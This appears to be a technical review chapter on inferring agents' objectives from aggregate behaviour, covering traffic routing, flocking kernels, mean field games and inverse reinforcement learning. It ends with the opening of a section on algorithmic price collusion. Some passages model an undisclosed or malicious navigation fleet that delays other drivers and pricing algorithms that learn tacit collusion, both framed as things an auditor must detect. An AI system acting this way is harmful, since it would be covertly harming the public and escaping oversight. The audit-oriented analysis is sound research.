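| Explanation | 100 vehicles | 150 vehicles | 100 vehicles, highway takes 72 minutes | Bridge crossing with 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 min |
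| Selfish drivers, slower bridge (1.2x minutes) | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 min |
| Fleet minimising total time | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 min |
| Drivers who count congestion twice or pay the matching toll | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 min |
| Drivers who would spend 30 extra minutes to avoid the bridge | 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 min |

If 50 vehicles use the bridge and it takes them 30 minutes, drivers on the highway could save half an hour by switching, so they can't be minimising only their own travel time. Roadworks on the highway would distinguish drivers who dislike the bridge itself from those who respond to congestion. The auditor can also look up whether the bridge has a toll.

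This still does not distinguish the fleet from drivers who count congestion twice. A road with a more sharply curved delay function could distinguish them, because on a road that follows the Bureau's formula the fleet would act as if congestion counted five times rather than twice. No such road would distinguish the fleet from individual altruists who count exactly the delay they cause others.

Changes in demand can help distinguish a population of drivers with different motives from a uniform one. If 40 altruists share the roads with 60 selfish drivers, the selfish drivers take the bridge and the altruists take the highway. The bridge would also carry 60 vehicles if all 100 drivers gave other people's delays two-thirds of the weight of their own. If traffic rises to 150 vehicles and the mix of drivers stays the same, the bridge carries 90 vehicles if the population is mixed but still 60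 if it is uniform.

Total travel time is also a poor guide to motives. Yi and Wei give conditions under which replacing selfish drivers with altruistic vehicles increases total travel time. The remaining selfish drivers can respond by moving to roads where they cause more delay.

### Estimates from road networks

Zhang and colleagues applied the inverse method to real data to estimate the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time under selfish routing divided by the lowest total possible. In the example with the highway and the bridge, it is 6,000/4,500, or 1.33. They had average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. From these they inferred the total flow on each road in three highway networks, then estimated the trips being made and a cost curve shared by all roads and drivers. For afternoon rush hours in April, the price of anarchy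 averaged about 1.5 in each network, although in one of them it was close to 1 on some days and more than 2.2 on others.

These figures depend on the assumption that the drivers were selfish. If the method were applied to the fleet that puts 50 vehicles on the bridge, it would give an inferred travel time of 1.2x and a best arrangement with only 25 vehicles there. The resulting price of anarchy would be 6,000/5,250, or 1.14, even though the traffic was already perfectly coordinated. The Massachusetts speeds measure travel time, so they could help test whether drivers took the quickest routes, but Zhang and colleagues assumed that they did.

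The curve also seems to reflect more than the roads. The estimated cost rose faster with traffic during rush hours than at other times, even on the same roads. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rush-hour congestion, but the curve already accounts for the amount of traffic. Quiet periods may reveal too little of the curve to estimate it well, or rush-hour drivers may have different preferences.

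*Data-Driven Estimation of Travel Latency Cost Functions via Inverse Optimization* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2017) extends the method to several kinds of vehicle, using separate flows for each class. It simulates cars and trucks on networks based on Sioux Falls, a district of Berlin, and Anaheim. Most of the recovered curves were close to the true ones. But cars and trucks shared the same congestion curve, and the method was given the facts that a truck causes twice as much congestion as a car and takes 10 percent longer on an empty road. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover how roads respond to mixed traffic, but not that it can discover what each class of driver wants.

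Allen, Dickerson and Gabriel (2021), in *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games*, let each player have its own costs. In a generalised Nash game, each player's choices limit what the others can do, here because each road has a fixed capacity. They gave the method every player's simulated flow on every road and a range containing the unknown costs. They assumed that all players valued an extra unit of capacity on a full road equally, even when their costs differed.

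The recovered costs reproduced the flows almost exactly but could still be badly wrong. In one test, ten players with identical costs travelled between all pairs of junctions on a grid with 48 roads. The recovered flows differed from the true ones by a total of 0.000008. The cost parameters for congestion differed from their true values by 2.48, and those for using an empty road by 22.4, both measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. An error of 22.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 3.2 per road. The true values lay between 2 and 10, so this is about as bad as guessing at random within that range.

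One reason is that adding potentials to the costs leaves behaviour unchanged, which also made the delivery robot's rewards ambiguous. Suppose the cost of every road into a junction rises by one unit and the cost of every road out of it falls by one unit. Any route through the junction costs the same as before. Routes that start there all cost one unit less, and routes that end there all cost one unit more, so no player has a reason to change route. Even complete records of every player's flows can't reveal such a change in costs.

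### Finding a fleet in the traffic

A navigation service could coordinate its users without telling the city how. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, mention Google Maps as a system whose workings are undisclosed but whose instructions many drivers follow. They model a fleet operator that sees the other drivers' choices each day and then routes its own vehicles to minimise

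λ_H × (the other drivers' total time) + λ_F × (the fleet's total time).

A selfish fleet has weights λ_H = 0 and λ_F = 1, and a fleet that serves everybody equally has λ_H = λ_F = 1. A malicious fleet, which tries only to delay the others, has λ_H = −1 and λ_F = 0.

Jamróz and Kucharski prove that, under mild assumptions about congestion, a city that sees only total flows can work out which routes the fleet took if the fleet gives more weight to its own time than to other drivers' time. Suppose half of the 100 vehicles belong to a selfish fleet, and h of the other 50 drivers take the bridge. The fleet's best response is to send 50 − h/2 of its vehicles over the bridge, which makes the total 50 + h/2. If the city counts 60 vehicles there, it can conclude that 20 are independent and 40 belong to the fleet. A fleet that minimises everyone's travel time always brings the total to 50, so the city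 can't tell from the count where the fleet's vehicles are.

However, the city must already know the fleet's size and objective. A malicious fleet would send all 50 of its vehicles over the bridge to slow down the drivers there, so a count of 60 would also fit a malicious fleet and 10 independent drivers. Only a count above 75 would rule out the selfish fleet. If the city knew that independent drivers' choices varied from day to day, counts over many days could give a clue to the objective. A total that stayed at 50 would suggest that someone was offsetting that variation.

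An auditor can learn more about how travellers choose from records of individuals over time. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) models how travellers change routes from day to day and proves that the model's parameters are identifiable if the auditor also observes the routes' costs. This requires at least three days of data. On some day before the last two, the difference in cost between two routes must also differ from the difference in their initial values in the model. The variation needed is small, but the auditor has to know in advance which costs the travellers respond to.

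## Can the rules individuals follow be inferred from how a group moves?

Unlike drivers, who choose between a few routes and respond to the total traffic on each, birds in a flock or people in a crowd can move in any direction and respond mostly to whoever is nearby. Researchers who study flocks and crowds usually look for the rule each individual follows (what it does given where the others are) before they look for its objective. Both are hard to infer from the pattern the group forms.

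### Mild preferences and strong patterns

The classic demonstration is Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which simulated two groups whose members choose homes based on who their neighbours are. In the textbook version in Runestone Academy's *Schelling's Model*, each house has eight adjacent houses, about 10 percent of houses are empty, and there are roughly as many red residents as blue. A resident stays if at least two neighbours share their colour and moves otherwise.

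This rule is undemanding: in a random arrangement, only about 6 percent of residents would want to move. But each move changes the neighbourhood the resident leaves and the one they enter, which can push others to move, and clusters can grow. The same residents would also be content on a checkerboard of alternating colours, where everyone has four neighbours of each colour. The same preference is compatible with both the clusters and the checkerboard.

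Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, found that complete separation can prevail almost all of the time even when every resident prefers a mixed neighbourhood. Suppose there are two districts of 100 homes each, and residents are happiest with an even mix. A resident's comfort falls by one unit for each percentage point by which their own group exceeds half of their district, and by three units for each point by which it falls short.

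Suppose chance moves leave district A with 52 red and 48 blue residents, and district B with the reverse. A blue resident of A is two points short of half and loses 6 units. If that resident swaps homes with a red resident of B, B becomes 53 percent blue and the blue resident loses only 3 units. The red resident gains as much. Nobody gains from a swap in the other direction, so the swaps continue until A is entirely red and B entirely blue. Everyone now loses 50 units, although they would lose nothing in an even mix. Nobody moves back alone, because a resident who did would lose 147 units.

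An auditor who saw only the final map might conclude that the two groups strongly dislike each other. Schelling warned that one usually can't infer individual motives from aggregate patterns. Records of individual moves would be much more informative. In the example, blue residents leave a district where they make up 48 percent but would stay at 50 percent. Residents who wanted no red neighbours at all would leave even a district that was 90 percent blue.

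### Fitting rules to individual tracks

The rules birds follow are hard to infer from how a flock moves, because many different rules produce realistic flocks. *Multi-scale Inference of Interaction Rules in Animal Groups Using Bayesian Model Selection* notes that every model in the literature can reproduce key features of at least one real system. One dispute is whether a starling responds to all the birds within a certain distance, or to a fixed number of nearest neighbours at any distance.

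Eriksson, Nilsson Jacobi and colleagues (2009), in *Determining interaction rules in animal swarms*, proposed answering such questions with force matching, a technique from molecular simulation. An observer calculates an animal's acceleration from three consecutive positions. Each candidate rule predicts an acceleration for the same moment, and the method finds the rule strengths that minimize the mean squared difference between the predicted and observed accelerations.

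Eriksson and colleagues had no tracks of real starlings, so they simulated flocks of 200 animals whose rule they knew. The candidate rules included attraction to and alignment with neighbours, defined either as those within one of 12 distances or as the nearest one to ten. When they fitted only the wrong type of rule, its estimated strengths were significantly different from zero, so an auditor who tried one type at a time would have found support for both. When they fitted all the candidates together, the method identified the true rule and estimated its strength correctly.

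A likely reason is that in an evenly spaced flock, the neighbours within a given distance of an animal are mostly the same as its nearest few, so both types of rule predict similar movements. Their predictions differ only where the flock is unusually dense or sparse, and a joint fit can use those cases to separate the rules. Even the joint fit assigned small but statistically significant strengths to some rules that were not used in the simulation, so an auditor has to look at the size of each estimate as well as its significance. The method also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that all the animals, or all those in a recognisable class, follow the same one.

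For *Inferring individual rules from collective behavior*, Lukeman, Li and Edelstein-Keshet (2010) photographed surf scoters, a kind of sea duck, on the water at Vancouver over two weeks. From 13 sequences, with up to 200 ducks per frame, they reconstructed more than 75,000 positions and averaged them into a map of where a typical duck's neighbours are. The area right around the duck was empty. Neighbours were most often about one and a half body lengths away, and more often directly ahead or behind than to the side.

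The tracks are also evidence that the ducks swam in the same direction because they aligned with those around them. The farther apart two ducks were, the more their headings differed. If each duck had simply been heading for the same feeding site, the difference would not have grown with distance.

Lukeman and colleagues simulated flocks under a series of rules and compared the resulting maps with the real one. Attraction and repulsion alone gave the right distances but not the preference for neighbours ahead. Adding alignment improved the match but still didn't produce that preference. Adding a blind spot behind each duck put too many neighbours at the sides. The rule that worked added a weak response to the single nearest duck within 30 degrees of straight ahead. In the best fit, this response had a weight of only 0.08, compared with 8.5 for repulsion, but the model couldn't reproduce the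 preference for neighbours ahead, one of the flock's most visible features, without it. As with segregation, a strong group pattern can therefore come from a weak individual response.

### Estimating an interaction kernel

Both of these studies chose from a list of possible rules. Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, avoid such a list by estimating an interaction kernel, a function φ(r) that gives how strongly one individual's position affects another's movement at distance r. In the simplest version, individual i moves with velocity

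vᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)eᵢⱼ,

where N is the size of the group, rᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j, and eᵢⱼ is an arrow of length one pointing from i to j. A positive φ means attraction and a negative φ means repulsion.

The auditor observes only each individual's velocity, which combines the influence of all the others, and must infer φ from these velocities. The method divides the range of distances into short intervals, approximates φ with a simple function on each one, and uses least squares to find the functions that best reproduce the observed velocities. Because φ depends only on distance, the error shrinks with more recordings as fast as it would when fitting an ordinary one-variable curve to data points, regardless of how many individuals there are.

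The auditor can't learn anything about distances at which no pair ever appears. If no two individuals come within half a metre of each other, φ(0.4) never affects any velocity, so every value fits the data equally well. This is why the ducks' map has an empty area. The empty area shows that something keeps the ducks apart, but not how strongly they would react if pushed together.

The auditor may be unable to recover φ even at distances that do occur, because influences can cancel. Suppose three people stand in a line with equal gaps d. The middle person stays put because the influences from either side cancel. The person on the left moves at a speed of (φ(d) + φ(2d))/3, and the person on the right moves at the same speed in the opposite direction. The gaps stay equal as the line stretches or shrinks, so the auditor learns only the sum φ(d) + φ(2d). If the gaps vary between 1 and 1.9 metres,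 adding 1 to φ at those distances and subtracting 1 between 2 and 3.8 metres would change no one's movement. The auditor therefore can't tell whether people are drawn to their immediate neighbours and repelled by the person beyond, or the other way round.

A single uneven arrangement resolves the ambiguity. If the gaps are 1 and 2 metres, the middle person's velocity gives φ(2) − φ(1). Combining this difference with the sum φ(1) + φ(2) from the symmetrical line gives both values.

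The coercivity condition rules out such cancellation. Let h be the difference between two candidate kernels. The condition requires that the mean squared velocity produced by h alone is at least some positive constant c times the mean square of h itself, over the distances that actually occur. Two different kernels must then predict different movements. Li, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *On the identifiability of interaction functions in systems of interacting particles*, prove for systems with random noise that φ is identifiable exactly when every nonzero h satisfies

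average of h(r₁₂)h(r₁₃)cos θ > −(average of h²)/(N − 2),

where r₁₂ and r₁₃ are an individual's distances from two others and θ is the angle between their directions. The left-hand side is negative when the two influences tend to cancel. A small group can tolerate some cancellation, but the allowance of 1/(N − 2) shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Li and colleagues' own coercivity condition is stricter and allows none, so it always guarantees identifiability and becomes necessary only in an infinitely large group.

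They could prove it only for limited cases, such as attraction proportional to distance and certain other kernels in groups of three. For other cases, the auditor can check it numerically on the data. Groups with several kinds of members are harder. With predators and prey, there are four kernels to find, because each kind can respond to its own kind and to the other. *Data-driven Learning of Interaction Laws in Multispecies Particle Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2025) warns that this problem may be ill-posed, meaning it may have no stable, unique solution.

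In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, seven simulated particles repelled each other at short range and attracted each other at long range. The estimated kernel was within about 7 percent of the true one and also predicted the movements of 28 particles well. A single recording was not enough, however long, because the particles soon settled into a fixed pattern and stopped producing new distances. Many short recordings from different starting positions worked much better.

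### When only the density is visible

An auditor of a large crowd may have no individual tracks, only a record of how dense the crowd is at each place and time. If everyone follows the same rule and the crowd is large enough, its density f changes according to

∂f/∂t + ∇·((w\*f)f) = 0.

Here the interaction kernel w is written as a velocity, so w(x − y) is what a person at y contributes to the velocity of a person at x. The term w\*f averages these contributions over the whole crowd, which gives the velocity at each place. Multiplying this velocity by f gives the flow of people. ∇· measures how much more flows out of a place than into it, and the density falls where this is positive.

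The density record therefore gives the net outflow at every place. In a corridor, adding up the net outflow from a closed end gives the flow at each point, and dividing the flow by the density gives the velocity. In an open square, however, people can move in ways that leave the net outflow at zero everywhere.

In a hypothetical circular crowd, each person makes every other person move at right angles to the line between them, at 0.1 metres per second for each metre of distance. Averaging these effects over the crowd gives a steady rotation. Someone 10 metres from the centre walks at one metre per second, and everybody completes a circle in about 63 seconds. The density never changes, because whenever someone leaves a spot, another person at the same distance from the centre takes it. A film of the density would therefore look the same if the crowd were turning the other way or standing still.

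Any sideways influence that depends only on distance has this effect in a circular crowd, and any attraction or repulsion acts as if the sideways influence weren't there. The rotation would be visible in an oblong crowd, because its outline would turn. Tracking one identifiable person would also reveal it.

In *Identifiability of interaction kernels in mean-field equations of interacting particles*, Lang and Lu (2021) assume that the interaction comes from a potential, as gravity does, which rules out sideways influences. They also allow for random individual movement. Under these assumptions, they work out which kernels a given density record can determine. Even when only one kernel fits, the problem is ill-posed, because tiny errors in the measured density can cause large errors in the kernel. The margin that helped with small groups is gone, and averaging over the crowd smooths away the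 details.

The smoothing can be severe. A crowd along a corridor might have a bell-shaped density with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Averaging would then reduce a ripple in the kernel that repeats every 40 metres to 29 percent of its size, which an auditor could plausibly detect. A ripple that repeats every 10 metres would shrink by a factor of nearly 400 million. The auditor might learn that people are generally drawn together but could not learn how much personal space they want. A crowd with dense, sharp-edged clumps would preserve more detail.

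The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the fit to discourage large or wildly varying kernels. This makes the estimate stable, but the missing detail comes from the penalty instead of the data. Lang and Lu found that weighting the penalty by how often each distance occurs gave more accurate estimates than treating all distances alike. The results can be good with clean simulated data. In *Learning interaction kernels in mean-field equations of 1st-order systems of interacting particles* (2020), their method recovered kernels for spreading opinions, granular material, and particles that attract and repel each other. Refining the grid improved accuracy more slowly when the true kernel had jumps or grew without limit at short range.

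### Do individual tracks and densities lead to the same kernel?

An auditor with density data can fit the density equation directly, or simulate a finite number of individuals and adjust their rule until the simulation reproduces the density. *Inference of Interacting Kernel in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Both improve a guess about the kernel step by step, using a gradient that measures how much the mismatch with the data would change if the kernel changed slightly at each displacement.

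If the starting density consists of exactly the N simulated individuals, the two gradients are identical. If the auditor draws the N individuals at random from a smooth density, the gradients differ, because the individuals' random starting positions affect how they influence each other. Chen and colleagues prove that the typical difference, measured after some smoothing, shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2). Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 reduces the bound tenfold. In their simulations with 20 to 1,000 individuals, the difference shrank slightly faster.

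This rate applies to the gap between two ways of calculating a gradient, not to the error in the recovered kernel. If two kernels produce the same density, as in the rotating crowd, neither approach distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues also tried to recover a kernel with three unknown coefficients, and the error fell about tenfold within 100 steps. But their only data was a single number measuring how spread out the crowd was at the end. Many combinations of three coefficients would match that number, so the drop in error must have depended partly on the starting guess.

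### From a rule to an objective

Even a perfectly recovered rule does not determine the objective, much as a robot's behaviour was compatible with several rewards. Lu and colleagues point out that individuals in their basic model move to reduce a shared potential energy, the sum of a cost Φ(r) over all pairs. This movement is equally consistent with individuals having a common goal and with each being selfish.

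Suppose two people near each other feel equal discomfort, which depends only on the distance between them. A selfish person moves in whatever direction reduces their own discomfort fastest, while an altruist does the same for everyone's total discomfort. When the altruist steps away from somebody, both of them benefit equally, so the direction that reduces the altruist's own discomfort fastest also reduces the total fastest, at twice the rate. The altruist therefore moves just like a selfish person who dislikes crowding twice as much. An observer could tell them apart by watching each one next to someone known not to mind crowds, because the altruist would move away half as fast as before and the selfish person would not slow down.

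The ducks' rule has several possible purposes too. Lukeman and colleagues suggest that following the duck ahead could help a scoter find patches of mussels, and that staying close to others could protect it from gulls that steal food. Keeping an even distance might help the flock queue for its dives. These purposes could all lead to the same behaviour on an ordinary day, but they should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If ducks bunch together for protection, for instance, they should spread out where there are no gulls.

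The rules individuals follow can change with circumstances. Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, found that wild jackdaws flying to their roosts respond to a fixed number of neighbours, while in another context they respond to neighbours according to distance. An auditor who had recovered only the first rule would mispredict the birds' behaviour in the second context. An auditor who knew what the birds were trying to achieve might have predicted the switch. The switch is also evidence about the objective, because it rules out any objective for which the same rule would be best in both contexts.

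All of these rules depend only on where the others are now. People can also plan ahead, for example by leaving a concert before the last song to avoid a crowd that hasn't formed yet.

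## Can the distribution of a large population reveal what its members optimise?

Drivers who leave early to beat rush hour are responding to a crowd they expect to form. The standard model of such planning in very large populations is the mean field game. Each member of the population has too many others to keep track of, so it responds only to the mean field, the distribution of the whole population. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced these games in 2006, as did Peter Caines, Minyi Huang and Roland Malhamé, working independently.

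In the basic version, each member chooses a velocity while random jostling pushes them about. Moving at velocity v costs ½|v|² per unit of time. Members also pay a running cost F(x, m), which depends on the place x and the density m of people there, and a terminal cost G when the game ends at time T. Liu, Lo and Zhang (2025), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, write the game as two equations:

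−∂u/∂t − Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, m)

∂m/∂t − Δm − ∇·(m∇u) = 0

The first equation describes how each member plans. The value function u(x,t) is the lowest expected total cost for a member at x from time t until the end. Members compute u backwards from the terminal cost, using the crowd they expect. Their best velocity is −∇u, the direction in which u falls fastest. The second equation runs forwards from the starting crowd and describes how the density changes as everyone follows their plan. The Δm term accounts for the spreading caused by jostling. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, the members' plans produce the crowd they expected.

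### What a settled crowd reveals

If the game goes on long enough, the density can settle. People still move about, but their movement towards places where the value function u is lower exactly balances the spreading from jostling, so ∇m = −m∇u everywhere. This means m is proportional to exp(−u). If one place is twice as crowded as another, its u is lower by log 2, about 0.69. The auditor can therefore recover u from the density, up to an added constant.

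The running cost follows from the first equation. In a settled crowd, the time derivative gives way to a constant λ, the average cost per unit of time. Replacing u with −ln m then gives

F(x, m(x)) = λ + Δ ln m + ½|∇ ln m|².

Every term on the right-hand side except λ can be computed from the density. If a crowd along a street is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the running cost at distance x from the centre is x²/(2s⁴) higher than at the centre. A crowd half as wide therefore implies a running cost that rises sixteen times as steeply.

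Recovering F from the density alone depends on the assumptions about movement. If the penalty for walking is twice what the auditor assumes, the differences in F are twice as large too. The model also assumes that everyone moves straight down the slope of u, which rules out circling crowds like the one in the last section. The formula is sensitive to measurement errors because it uses second derivatives. If a small ripple in the measured density becomes ten times finer but keeps the same height, it causes a hundred times as much error in F.

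### Liking a place or liking its crowd

The formula gives the running cost at each place only for the density that the auditor observed there. Suppose the running cost is

F(x, m) = V(x) + k·m,

where V(x) is the cost of the place itself and k is the cost of crowding. A positive k means that people dislike crowds, and a negative k means that they like company. For any k, the auditor can subtract k·m(x) from the calculated cost and call the rest V(x), so every k fits the data perfectly.

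For example, visitors walk around a circular promenade with a fountain. Their density is 1 + 0.1 cos x, where x is the angle from the fountain, so it is 10 percent above average at the fountain and 10 percent below on the far side. According to the formula, the running cost is about 0.2 lower at the fountain. Visitors who don't mind crowds would produce this density if the fountain alone accounted for that difference. Visitors who dislike crowds but like the fountain twice as much would produce the same density. If k is −1, visitors don't care about the fountain and gather there only because others do.

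A second density can separate these explanations. The table shows approximately what would happen if twice as many people came.

| Visitors' attitude to crowds | k | Advantage of the fountain itself | Extra density at the fountain, usual number | Extra density at the fountain, twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.20 | 10% | 10% |
| Dislike crowds | 1 | 0.40 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Like company | −0.25 | 0.15 | 10% | 15% |

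If the extra density falls to 6.7 percent, the formula gives a new cost difference of about 0.13. The fountain is now more crowded than the far side by 0.27, up from 0.2. The fountain's own advantage minus 0.2k must therefore equal 0.2, and the same advantage minus 0.27k must equal 0.13. Solving these gives k = 1 and an advantage of 0.4.

This works only if V, k, the effort of walking and the amount of jostling are the same on both days. The extra visitors must have the same tastes as the usual ones, and both crowds must have had time to settle. If more people came because a band was playing at the fountain, V has changed too. A known change in V, such as a fee for sitting near the fountain, could be used instead of a larger crowd.

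Two good measurements are enough only because k is a single number. Crowding might instead bother people more at the fountain than elsewhere, or more in a dense crowd than in a thin one. Each settled crowd shows F at only one density per place, so the auditor would need many different crowds to recover the whole function.

### When the costs are identifiable

Liu, Lo and Zhang ask when such data determine both F and G completely. In their main setting, the observer can start the game with any crowd and learns the value function at every place at time 0. Even with this much data, different costs can produce the same observations.

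One of their examples has no terminal cost and a running cost of either

x(T − 2t) + t²(T − t)²/2 or 2x(T − 2t) + 2t²(T − t)².

The value functions are −xt(T − t) and −2xt(T − t). Both are zero at time 0, wherever a member starts and whatever the starting crowd, so an observer who sees only the value function at time 0 can't tell the two costs apart. Members move to the right twice as fast under the second cost, which anyone watching the crowd could see. A simpler example is charging everyone c per minute and refunding cT at the end, which also leaves the value function at time 0 unchanged.

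To exclude such cases, Liu and colleagues assume that F(x,0) = 0 and G(x,0) = 0, meaning that an empty place costs nothing. The costs in both examples don't depend on the crowd, so they would have to be zero. But this assumption also removes V(x), so any preference for a place has to be attributed to its crowd. On the promenade, with the same k everywhere, the auditor would have to conclude that k = −1, even if everybody had come to see the fountain.

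With this assumption, their main theorem says that the value function at time 0, known for every starting crowd, determines F and G at every place and every density. It covers costs that don't change over time and that can be written as a power series in the density,

F(x, m) = F₁(x)m + F₂(x)m²/2 + …

The proof starts with a very small crowd, where only the first term matters. The way u responds to small crowds of different shapes reveals F₁. The terminal cost's first term also affects u, but its effect can be separated from that of F₁ because fine ripples in a crowd fade faster than broad ones and so have less effect on the terminal cost. Combining two small crowds then reveals the second terms, and later terms are found in the same way.

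An outside auditor will rarely have such data. They would have to rearrange the crowd at will, including nearly emptying the space, without changing anybody's objective. They would also need u, the expected future cost, which doesn't appear in any count of people. Tracking individuals' velocities would reveal the slope of u but not its level, because members move at −∇u. If the members are programs that calculate expected costs to plan, their internal records might contain u itself.

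Another version of the theorem also recovers how costly movement is at each place, if the observer can choose the terminal cost as well as the starting crowd. A further version covers several populations, such as commuters and tourists, whose costs can depend on each other's densities. The value functions of all the populations, for every combination of small starting crowds, determine all the costs. If the populations have the same cost functions, the value function of one population is enough.

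A single measurement can be enough if the auditor already knows almost everything about the objective. Suppose the auditor knows that F = αmᵏ and knows k, but not α. In a uniform crowd of density c, no agent has a reason to move anywhere in particular, and u falls by αcᵏT between the start and the end, so measuring this fall gives α. Almost all of the information about the objective then comes from the assumed formula.

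Liu and Lo (2025), in *Simultaneously decoding the unknown stationary state and function parameters*, consider an observer who can't see inside the space. The observer waits for the crowd to settle, makes small changes at the boundary, and records both the density and the value function there. Under their assumptions, these records determine the running cost, the cost of movement and how the settled crowd is distributed inside. For a stadium, this would mean working out where people stand, and why, from measurements at the gates, but those measurements would have to include the expected future costs of the people there.

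### The population's reward and the individual's

Inverse reinforcement learning uses records of what members do, which auditors are more likely to have. In *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017) applied it to 406 Twitter users in Atlanta. For 27 days, they recorded the share of users who posted about each of 15 topics in every hour from 9 am to midnight (densities) and how users switched between topics (flows).

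They treated the whole population as a single decision-maker. Its state is the distribution over topics, its action is a table of switching probabilities, and its reward is the average reward of all the users. This let them apply a single-agent method. The reward it recovered was highest when users were concentrated on popular topics and switching to even more popular ones. On six days outside its training data, the model's error in predicting the final distribution was 58 percent smaller than that of a standard statistical forecast.

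This is weak evidence that the users wanted to join popular topics. Yang and colleagues say the connection between the reward and anything the population optimises needs more study. Their model of behaviour already made the chance of switching between two topics depend on the difference in their popularity. Twitter also showed users the topics trending in their region by default, so users may have moved to popular topics simply because they saw them more often.

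More generally, *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* shows that treating a population as one decision-maker is valid only if its members fully cooperate. A single decision-maker considers how each member's action changes the crowd for everyone else, as the fleet operator did on the bridge, while a selfish member ignores this. An auditor who wrongly assumes cooperation will therefore infer the wrong reward.

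The error can reverse the sign of an effect. In one of the paper's simulated games, 100 firms repeatedly decide whether to invest in product quality. In each round, a firm gains 0.03 for every point of its own quality, loses 0.2 for every point of the industry's average quality, and pays 0.2 if it invests. Quality never falls, so a firm with a poor product soon recovers the cost of investing. But if every firm's quality rises by one point, each is 0.17 worse off per round, so cooperating firms would never invest. An auditor who sees the firms investing and assumes that they cooperate must conclude that higher quality benefits the industry as a whole.

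The paper's alternative method uses the records of individual agents. It first estimates the crowd's distribution by counting how often the agents are in each state. It then treats this distribution as a fixed part of the environment and looks for a reward function under which no individual could do better by switching from the observed policy. Despite its name, the method assumes that all agents share one reward function, so it wouldn't detect differences between their objectives.

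The paper tested both methods by learning rewards from ten runs and then changing the rules of the games. Under the new rules, it compared the best cooperative policy for each learned reward with the best one for the true reward. In the investment game, the individual method's policy differed from the correct one by 0.31 and the population method's by 1.13 (0 means identical policies). In a game about the spread of malware, the figures were 0.41 and 1.47. The individual method's advantage was much smaller in rock-paper-scissors, at 7.09 against 7.55. In two cooperative games, where treating the population as one decision-maker is valid, the methods performed about equally well. The individual method needed fewer runs, since each run provided 100 individual records but only one record of the population.

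The paper proves that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among the solutions, but so is a reward of zero for everything, as in smaller games. Outperforming the population method therefore doesn't mean that the reward is identifiable.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

More recent methods deal with this ambiguity by adding a rule for choosing between explanations. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) uses the maximum causal entropy principle. The auditor chooses some features of behaviour, such as travel times or tolls, and calculates their averages from the agents' records. Many policies would produce the same averages, and the principle selects the most random of them to assume as little as possible beyond the data.

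If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, all policies with the same feature averages earn the same reward. The selected policy is therefore as good as the agents' own, even though the auditor doesn't know the weights. The selected policy has the softmax form, so the same behaviour is still compatible with many rewards, as it was for a single agent.

Anahtarci and colleagues let the reward take complicated shapes by allowing it to depend on a very large set of features. These are defined by a kernel, which here measures how similar two situations are, not how individuals influence each other. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse depending on their situation, the error in the recovered policy was less than a tenth of that from a linear reward with about as many parameters. The method assumes that the population is in a stationary equilibrium, that there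 are finitely many states and actions, and that the auditor knows how actions lead from one state to another. It also assumes that the population's distribution and the average features are known exactly, although in practice the auditor would estimate them from the agents' records.

That method discounts future rewards. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to agents that care about their long-run average reward, which may suit a program that runs indefinitely. Without discounting, they must also assume that an agent's starting state eventually stops mattering, whatever policy the agent follows. This excludes the investment game, where a firm that never invests keeps its initial quality forever. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely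 matched the agents' actual ones. But Alkır and colleagues aim to recover a policy, and the reward appears only implicitly.

A policy is enough to predict what the agents will do in the same crowd, but not in a different one. Both methods use records from a single settled crowd, so they have the same problem as the auditor on the promenade, who could know every visitor's movements on an ordinary day and still not know whether they came for the fountain or for each other. The kernel method can calculate a reward for a crowd twice as large, but the result depends on which situations the kernel treats as similar, and the data can't confirm it. To learn how the reward depends on the crowd, the auditor would have to record the same visitors on a busier or quieter day.

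## Do high prices set by algorithms show that the algorithms collude?

A seller with only one or two rivals can watch and respond to each rival's price instead of responding to a crowd as a whole. This makes tacit collusion possible, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to punish a price cut with cuts of their own. Regulators worry that pricing algorithms could learn to do this without being told to. An auditor who sees high prices has to work out whether the threat of such punishment keeps them high.

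### How a threat keeps prices high

Many experiments on this question use a market from Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, both set a price, and each customer buys one of the products or neither. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of the customers is

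q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

If the sellers met only once, each would charge 1.473 in the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925. A price index places any other price on a scale between these two:

(price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A price of 1.81 has an index of 0.337/0.452, or about 0.75. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive.

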